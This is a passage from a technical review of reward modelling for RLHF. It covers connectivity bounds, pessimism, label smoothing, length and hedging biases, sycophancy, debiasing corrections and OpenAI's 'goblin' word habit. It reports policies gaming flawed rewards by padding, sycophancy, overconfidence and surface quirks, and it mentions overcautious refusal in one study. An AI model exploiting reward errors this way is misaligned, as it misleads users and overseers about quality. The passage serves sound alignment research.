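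Stopping training somewhat later is less risky than it may seem, because the gradient on a correctly predicted pair shrinks exponentially as its reward gap grows. Ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 points to a gap that no label contradicts.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how much data a reward model needs. The margin of a pair is the true difference between its scores. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores of the responses on which developers will test the model:

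$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could represent, and $\Delta_f$ is the reward gap $f$ assigns to a pair. The numerator is the average squared difference between $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ on the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of $f-g$ across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A low value means two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree widely on the test responses.

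When every response has its own score and the test weights the responses equally, connectivity depends only on how often annotators compare each pair. For three responses, it equals 3 if annotators compare all pairs equally often. In the example with a thousand comparisons of A and B and one of A and C, it is about 0.0045.

If the true reward is among the functions the model can represent and all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted reward $\hat r$ satisfies

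$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\cdot\frac{1}{c_B}\left(R_n + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The left side is the average squared error in the predicted gap on test pairs, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. $R_n$ measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random labels on $n$ comparisons. The bound falls as $n$ grows and rises as connectivity falls. The other constants, $c_B=\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ and $M_B=\log(1+e^{2B})$, reflect how flat the logistic curve becomes at large gaps. $c_B$ drops from 0.1 when scores can reach 1 to 0.00005 when they can reach 5, where the guarantee is very weak.

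A reward model orders a pair of responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the reward gap between them is smaller than the margin, which is the size of the true gap. For any $k > 0$, its accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs with a margin of $k$ or more, minus the share with an error of $k$ or more. The share with an error of $k$ or more is at most the average squared error divided by $k^2$. For instance, if 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of pairs have an error of 0.5 or more, and accuracy is at least 74%.

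Pukdee and colleagues tested both quantities on artificial data with 16 responses. Spreading the true scores evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons, especially on the closest pairs. They then varied which responses served as the rejected ones. Connectivity was about 4 when this choice mildly favored low-scoring responses, but fell to 0.03 when the rejected responses were nearly always very bad, and to 0.006 when they were nearly always very good. Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses of similar quality therefore has a limit, since comparing only the best responses leaves the others poorly connected.

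Accuracy was consistently poor in these tests when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

### A test on real datasets

In the same paper, Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on four public preference datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback test set.

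| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Researchers comparing preference datasets concluded that a reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity to the test set. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produced large margins but had low connectivity, probably because they focus on safety. SHP had the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback had larger margins and the best accuracy.

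Four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two factors, and one comparison goes against it. PKU-SafeRLHF had a smaller margin than HH-RLHF and about a quarter of its connectivity, yet its accuracy was slightly higher. The theorem also concerns true margins, while the table reports learned ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to one, but these models got 18% to 26% of the test pairs wrong. Their margins are probably inflated, as one would expect after fitting nearly separable data.

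The connectivity figures also call for caution. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test comparisons follow the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scored only 0.0009 against its own test set. The measure depends on the worst of thousands of feature directions, and 10,000 pairs may be too few to estimate that direction well. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model, not with people.

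### An accurate estimate with a bad policy

A reward model can predict nearly all comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved this for linear rewards $r_\eta=\eta^\top\phi$ with bounded weights, which rule out infinite scores.

Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. With $d$ features, and apart from a small technical term, the maximum-likelihood weights satisfy

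$$\sqrt{(\hat\eta-\eta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\eta-\eta^*)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the scores can be. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted gap over the pairs that annotators actually compared. It shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so in this sense the estimate converges. For rankings, Zhu and colleagues showed that with enough data the Plackett-Luce likelihood gives a more precise estimate than splitting each ranking into pairs.

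The counterexample has four responses, A, B, C and D, and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A third weight, on a feature that no response has, is there only to make the weights sum to zero. The length of the weight vector cannot exceed 2. Annotators compare A with B in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons and B with C in the other, so they never see D.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted score if B beats C | Worst plausible score |
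|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them give an estimate of the second weight close to 0.1. B and C differ only in the first feature, and a single label determines the first weight. C is better, but the label favours B with probability 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood sets the first weight as high as the size limit allows, about 1.36, although its true value is −1. The greedy policy, which maximises the fitted reward, then outputs A, although D is better by one point. Zhu and colleagues proved that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$.

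The convergence result still holds because it averages over the compared pairs. With 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2.4 in the first weight affects one pair and adds only about 0.02 to the root-mean-square error. But the greedy policy chooses its response because of that weight.

A drift penalty reduces this failure but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference policy produces all four responses equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ produces A or B 80% of the time. Its average true reward is −0.74, compared with −0.45 for the reference policy.

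### Pessimism and coverage

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to score each response by the lowest value the data make plausible. They take all weights within a certain distance of the estimate, measured by $\Sigma$, as a confidence set, and choose the policy that does best under the worst weights in the set. For a single response the pessimistic score is approximately

$$\hat\eta^\top(\phi(y)-v)\;-\;\epsilon_n\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi(y)-v)\big\|,$$

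where $\epsilon_n$ is the radius of the confidence set, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The vector $v$ is a reference point, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the example it can be C's features.

The second term is large for a response that differs from the reference in ways annotators rarely compared. For A and B it does not shrink as $n$ grows, because the data always contain only one comparison that gives information about the first weight. The worst plausible scores for A and B, in the last column of the table, are lower than C's. For D the term shrinks towards zero, so with enough comparisons the pessimistic policy picks D.

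Pessimism can pick D even though no annotator saw it, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and annotators compared A with B thousands of times. In a linear model, coverage therefore depends on the feature differences between the compared responses, not on whether a particular response appears in the data.

The guarantee requires coverage only of a good policy, not of every response. The pessimistic policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most proportional to

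$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\cdot\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\big\|,$$

where the average is over prompts and the second factor is small if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy $\pi^*$. Connectivity is stricter, since it depends on the worst direction in the whole feature space. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

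The same bound holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so a policy trained with pessimism is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the comparisons cover. However, it misses responses that are excellent in ways annotators rarely judged.

Computing the confidence set for a neural network is difficult. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual drift penalty plays a similar role by keeping the policy near familiar text. This works only if the reference policy rarely produces the kinds of text that annotators rarely compared. The example doesn't meet that condition, because half of the text its reference policy produces has the poorly measured feature. Ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty more directly.

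### Smoothing the labels

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues look for a similar effect without a confidence set. Their method alternates between two updates. It first takes a training step of size $a$ on the current labels, which begin as 1 or 0. It then moves each label $y_i$ a fraction $b$ of the way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y_i \leftarrow (1-b)\,y_i + b\,\sigma(\Delta_i).$$

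When annotators have compared a pair many times, the score gap comes to match the observed preference frequency before the labels change much. The labels for a rarely compared pair move toward an even split before the scores change much, so the gap stays near its starting value of zero.

For a linear reward model this amounts to an ordinary penalty on large weights. Every training step moves the weights in proportion to the difference between labels and predictions, and every relabelling removes a fraction of the same difference. If the steps are small and the weights start at zero, adding up all the steps until labels and predictions agree gives

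$$\sum_i \big(y_i^{(0)}-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,x_i = \frac{b}{a}\,\eta,$$

where $y_i^{(0)}$ are the original labels. A fit with the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\eta\|^2$ satisfies the same equation with $\alpha=b/a$. The earlier table with two penalties therefore applies here as well: a ratio of 0.1 would leave C in first place, and a ratio of 2 would not. With a full neural network the features change during training, and the equivalence no longer holds exactly.

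Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. As they loosened the drift limit, smoothing reached the best response, while maximum likelihood and a pessimistic version ended up with worse ones. Pessimism probably failed because this test put no bound on the scores, and subtracting a finite penalty from an unbounded score does little. They ran only one random seed and note that results depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

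They also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset, after relabelling it with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold model generated the labels by the Bradley-Terry formula, which ruled out preferences that no single score can reproduce. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, whereas the smoothed model's loss kept falling. They then trained policies on the best checkpoint of each. The gold reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but continued to rise with the smoothed one.

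The neural-network version also returned to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss after every pass, so part of its stability comes from a form of early stopping. The ordinary reward model also benefited from early stopping, since the policy used its best checkpoint. This suggests that smoothing helped beyond the effect of early stopping.

### Hidden states and the sum-to-zero penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined how the network produces the widening reward gaps that separation encourages. A reward is the product of three factors: the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the hidden state (the list of features for a response), and the cosine of the angle between the two. In their experiments, the weight vector's length stayed near 1 throughout training. Widening the reward gap on a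 correctly ordered pair always increases the likelihood, so the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart. The hidden states' lengths also became more spread out, which Hong and colleagues consider a main cause of poor generalisation.

They propose adding a term to the loss that penalises the squared average of all the rewards in a training batch $\mathcal B$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)+r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)\right)^{2}.$$

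The formula only partly supports Hong and colleagues' description of this as a restraint on extreme scores. A batch with scores of +10 and −10 receives no penalty because its average is zero. Over random batches, the expected penalty is the square of the overall average score plus the variance of the pairs' average scores divided by the batch size. The penalty therefore pulls together the average scores of different prompts, which the Bradley-Terry likelihood does not constrain, but it does not directly limit the gap between the two scores in a pair. It can affect those gaps only indirectly, through the parameters that all prompts share.

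Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses by 17 language models, using another reward model's scores as the gold standard. On new prompts, the ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 for responses from the same 17 models, but 0.587 for responses from four new ones. Unfamiliar response styles therefore reduced agreement with the gold standard beyond any effect of new prompts. A policy may also develop unfamiliar styles during training.

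The penalised reward model agreed best with the gold standard in all four tests, and the lengths of its hidden states varied less. A loss designed to widen the gaps further did worse than ordinary training, as the explanation predicts. But scaling the rewards to remove the effect of length also did worse, so length appears to carry useful information. During policy training, the gold reward stopped improving halfway through with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

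Hong and colleagues tested the penalty on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a stronger dataset, using RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs by difficulty. At the strongest setting of the penalty, accuracy on hard pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The gain on hard pairs may matter more for policy training than the loss on easy ones. Policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward models wrote responses 40% shorter when the reward model had the penalty, and their win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, rose by 7%.

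## Surface features that reward models mistake for quality

A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood gives weight to any feature that helps predict people's choices. Better answers are often longer, so length helps with the prediction, and the model gives longer answers higher scores. Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts choices in the data without making a response better. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the feature's effect on the score but does not remove that effect.

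### How length earns a weight

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If a regression of wages on years of schooling leaves out ability, it overestimates the effect of schooling, because people with more ability tend to get more schooling. Reward models similarly overestimate the effect of length on human preference, because length correlates with quality and they can measure length almost exactly but quality only roughly.

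Suppose annotators care only about quality and ignore length. Across responses to a prompt, quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho=0.5$. The reward model's inputs are $\ell$ and a noisy reading of quality, $m=q+e$, where the error $e$ is independent, normal and has variance $s^2$. The best prediction of quality from these inputs is

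$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid m,\ell]=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}\,m+\frac{\rho\,s^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}\,\ell.$$

| Variance of the error in reading quality | Weight on the quality reading | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 1.125 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| No reading of quality at all | none | 0.50 |

A Bradley-Terry fit to the annotators' choices gives nearly the same ratio between the two weights. Both weights are somewhat smaller, by about 14% in the third row, because the part of quality that the model cannot detect acts as extra noise.

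In the third row, length has a weight of 0.3 even though no annotator paid attention to it, and unlimited comparisons would not change that. The weight is correct as a prediction, because a model that ignored length would predict people's choices less well for responses drawn in the same way. The weight would be lower if the model measured quality more accurately, and higher if annotators liked long answers for their own sake.

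Length stops predicting quality once something changes one without the other. For example, the two may correlate in the data because a strong model wrote longer answers than a weak one, but the policy in training can make its answers longer by padding them.

### How optimisation amplifies a small weight

A weight of 0.3 looks harmless. One standard deviation of extra length raises the predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 57%. But the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the weight. If length is standard normal under the reference policy and independent of everything else in the reward, its density under the optimal policy is proportional to

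$$e^{-\ell^2/2}\;e^{0.3\,\ell/\beta}\;\propto\; e^{-(\ell-0.3/\beta)^2/2}.$$

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but its mean is $0.3/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the mean moves by three standard deviations. If the reference policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the optimal policy's answers average 350. Only about one reference answer in 740 is at least that long. The shift adds 4.5 nats of KL divergence without improving quality.

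If several features are jointly normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and have weights $c$ in the reward, their vector of means shifts by $\Sigma c/\beta$. A feature with zero weight therefore also shifts if it is correlated with one that has a weight. For example, if the reference policy's longer answers are better, rewarding length also raises quality. The harm depends on whether the link between length and quality in the comparisons also holds in the text the policy can produce. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the shift, because real lengths are not normal and training usually stops short of the optimum.

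### Length, from reward to penalty

Length was the first of these features to be documented. *A Long Way to Go* (2024), by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, found that preferred responses in the usual datasets tend to be longer. It also found that optimisation makes policies write longer answers, which can inflate benchmark scores. Lamparth and colleagues summarise this work and count the effect among the main forms of reward hacking. Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for long answers.

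In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well that has worked by auditing five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. One of the Skywork models led the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

Their length test uses school mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of length. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same Llama model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version. The table shows how often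 each reward model did so. The last column gives the results for the longer version after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Correct solution, normal length | Correct solution, padded | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
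| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at normal length, so its 83.7% reflects the length of the padded solutions. The four newer models have the opposite bias: padding made the correct solution lose to the incorrect one more often, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues suspect that the data curation overcorrected, which is plausible, but they had no uncurated versions of the same models for comparison. A teacher might also reasonably mark down a simple sum explained in 477 words, but these models are at fault because they so often penalize padding more than a wrong answer.

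Even a single reward model's length bias has no fixed size or sign. The AllenAI model penalised padding most heavily in this test, but on RewardBench 2 its scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.37). When Fein and colleagues drew 64 responses to each of several hundred open-ended prompts and measured the correlation within each set, it was −0.06. Part of the discrepancy may come from pooling, because a correlation across prompts also reflects the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which has no effect on the policy.

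### Hedging, agreement and house style

Fein and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and stated each answer either plainly or after an admission of not being entirely sure. When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

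If both answers are wrong, the hedged one should score higher, since it misleads less. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model scored it higher only 0.7% of the time. This looks like omitted-variable bias again. Writers hedge more when they don't know the answer, so hedging predicts errors. A reward model that can't fully check the answer therefore relies partly on tone. Human raters also tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty, which would add to the effect.

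To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first, then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models scored it above the correct one from 24% of the time (Skywork Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa). The AllenAI model is recent and has strong benchmark results, but it did so 58% of the time, close to the worst rate.

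They also report that reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models. For 4,800 responses by 24 models, they measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each response, relative to the other nine, and correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that Qwen2.5-7B made relatively probable, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

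This is weaker evidence than the other tests because this test didn't hold quality fixed, and text that resembles a good model's output may simply be better. But for text typical of Llama-2-7B, the correlation was −0.21 with the Skywork Llama model and +0.16 with the DeBERTa model, so at least one of them must be responding to something other than quality.

Researchers who choose which features to test can easily miss the odder ones. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search in *Automatically finding reward model biases*. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wang's team rewrote responses without changing their length and compared the same Skywork Llama model's scores with a strong language model's verdicts. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model favoured 10 that the language model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated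 quotation from a named official.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model, on the list of numbers $h$ that the last layer turns into the score $\eta^\top h$. They average $h$ over padded solutions and over ordinary ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. The result is a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity. They then delete the part of $h$ that lies along $p$, which changes the score to

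$$\eta^\top\big(h-(p^\top h)\,p\big)=\eta^\top h-(\eta^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

The subtracted term is the part of the reward that comes from verbosity, to the extent that a single direction captures it. The method needs a few hundred examples and no retraining.

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty on hedged correct answers, which fell from an average of 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. It also narrowed the length gap in all five models, though not significantly in the Skywork Llama model, and reduced a bias towards options listed in certain positions in some models. With the length, hedging and position corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

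Deleting a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label with the highest reward matched the answer's correctness. The full correction raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. A half-strength correction left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged.

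The correction did not reduce sycophancy. On mathematics questions that the AllenAI model had originally got wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96% of the time before the correction, but only 28% afterwards. It also followed wrong suggestions more often, 89% of the time compared with 76% before. Users are often right, so agreement with them is evidence that an answer is correct. Fein and colleagues found that the models' internal numbers barely differ between agreement with a correct suggestion and agreement with a wrong one, so no single direction represents only agreement with wrong suggestions.

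They also class model style as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. A simple classifier could identify style from the models' internal activations moderately well, and deleting one direction reduced its accuracy to near chance in most of the models, much as it did for length.

The length correction helps only a little when a reward model chooses among ordinary samples. With 64 attempts at each mathematics problem, it raised the average accuracy of the chosen answer from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the DeBERTa model, and accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, correction slightly improved the choices of four of the reward models in a length-controlled automatic comparison, but the corrected AllenAI model's choices won only 46% of the time.

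### Corrections that pass their own test

Another approach treats the reward model as a black box. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, plots scores against length over many prompts, fits a smooth curve, and subtracts it from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated this method on the five reward models from the audit, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length, measured across all prompts together, from 0.32 to 0.04.

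But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12 on open-ended prompts and from 0.08 to 0.10 on mathematics. For the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A curve fitted across prompts cannot account for some questions needing longer answers than others.

Removing the effect of length entirely would be a mistake, since part of its correlation with reward reflects real content. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) on two other methods, balancing the lengths in the training data and splitting the reward into a length part and a quality part. Both methods weakened the correlation with length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer.

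### A length penalty that damaged confidence and accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues raise the main objection to debiasing. Spurious features are correlated with each other, so removing one from the reward may push the policy towards another. They call this reward bias substitution.

To demonstrate it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork Llama reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. They then tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions, and on trivia questions where the model had to write an answer and state how likely it was to be correct.

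| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But at the highest setting, the model's stated confidence in its trivia answers was 84%, while 41% of them were correct. Its confidence also became less predictive of which answers were correct. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

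Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy penalised for length drops hedging first because hedging adds words and the reward model already scores it lower, but their experiment does not establish this. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from wrong answers rather than more confident claims. They did not check whether the reward model gives higher scores for stated confidence when length is held fixed, or whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often. They used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%.

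Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the length penalty from *A Long Way to Go* on three language models with a different reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the remaining fault they identified was overcautious refusal. They did not compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty made the refusals worse.

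### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers usually evaluate a debiased reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that an evaluator cannot, in general, tell from any score computed on such a set whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it.

The proof is a counterexample with three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from that sum. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. By the earlier formula, the features' averages under the optimised policy are $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is now the features' covariance matrix over the reference policy's outputs. Removing length changes $c$ from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$, which at $\beta=1$ subtracts each feature's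 covariance with length from its average. The table shows the effect of this correction for four reference policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
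| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test scores are identical. The outcomes differ because the reference policies' outputs combine the features differently, and the test set contains no information about this difference.

The table reverses the sign of one correlation in the published proof. In the proof, length and confidence rise together, so the correction lowers confidence. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease. This definition seems too broad, because a penalty that made answers both shorter and less overconfident would count as having moved the bias.

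The theorem also assumes that the test responses do not come from the reference policy. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, an evaluator can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimised policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses the reference policy rarely produces. The theorem still applies to public benchmarks, which use one fixed set of responses to rank reward models for every possible policy.

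### Testing the optimised policy

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that propose or test ways to reduce biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these five results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation, which includes the method of Fein and colleagues. Twelve papers showed that the optimised policy improved, but did not track a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true reward. Where these measurements are missing, the methods may have reduced bias overall or only replaced one bias with another.

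The proposed remedy is to test the policy's outputs. A developer would run best-of-n or a short round of reinforcement learning with both the original and the corrected reward model, starting from at least two unrelated reference policies. The developer would then compare the outputs on length, confidence, sycophancy and an independent measure of quality, such as correctness. The developer should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because changing the spread acts like changing $\beta$.

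If quality falls, the developer can try applying smaller fractions of the correction. If any of them beats the original reward model, the full correction was too large. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that such measurements are enough to classify the outcome. This adds little, because the proof assumes we know the change in true reward and every spurious feature, which together define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has a complete list of spurious features. The test can show that a correction did not worsen the biases someone chose to measure, but detecting problems with other biases requires the independent measure of quality.

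### The goblins

At OpenAI, a surface feature, the choice of particular words, passed from a reward signal into a deployed product. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A check of its verbal habits found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase seemed harmless until GPT-5.4, when it became much more obvious.

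The words were concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered, whose instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as elsewhere. The instructions could explain some of this, but not why the words had become more common from one model to the next.

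OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher on average in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The developers had wanted playfulness, and creature metaphors apparently appeared alongside it often enough that the signal rewarded the metaphors themselves.

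The habit also spread to prompts where that reward never applied. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs made this worse. Some rewarded responses contained the words, the model produced more of them, and some of those outputs became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

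OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

The evidence covers every step from reward to behaviour, but it is observational. OpenAI did not report training a model without the suspect reward, which would have shown how much of the habit that reward caused. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured the words, not by how much, and outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were also more playful in other ways. Another reward with the same tendency could also have contributed to the spread to other prompts.

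OpenAI also does not say how it built the Nerdy reward. It may have been a model fitted to human comparisons, or a language model grading responses against a written description of the personality. Either could have overvalued mentions of goblins, so the case shows how rewarding a surface feature can affect a policy, but not that the error in this reward came from fitting human preferences.

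## Why optimisation selects for errors in the reward

A reward that slightly overrates mentions of goblins does little harm while the policy rarely mentions them. Optimisation makes overrated responses more common, whether the error comes from missing comparisons, a misjudgement that annotators share, or a surface feature. Decision analysts described this effect long before anyone trained a language model on a learned reward.

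### The selection argument

The proxy reward of a response is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error.

1. The error $X$ differs from one response to another.
2. Optimisation makes responses with a high $U$ more probable.
3. Positive errors are over-represented among responses with a high $U$, because a response can score highly by being good or by being overrated.
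4. The optimised policy's proxy reward therefore overstates its true reward.

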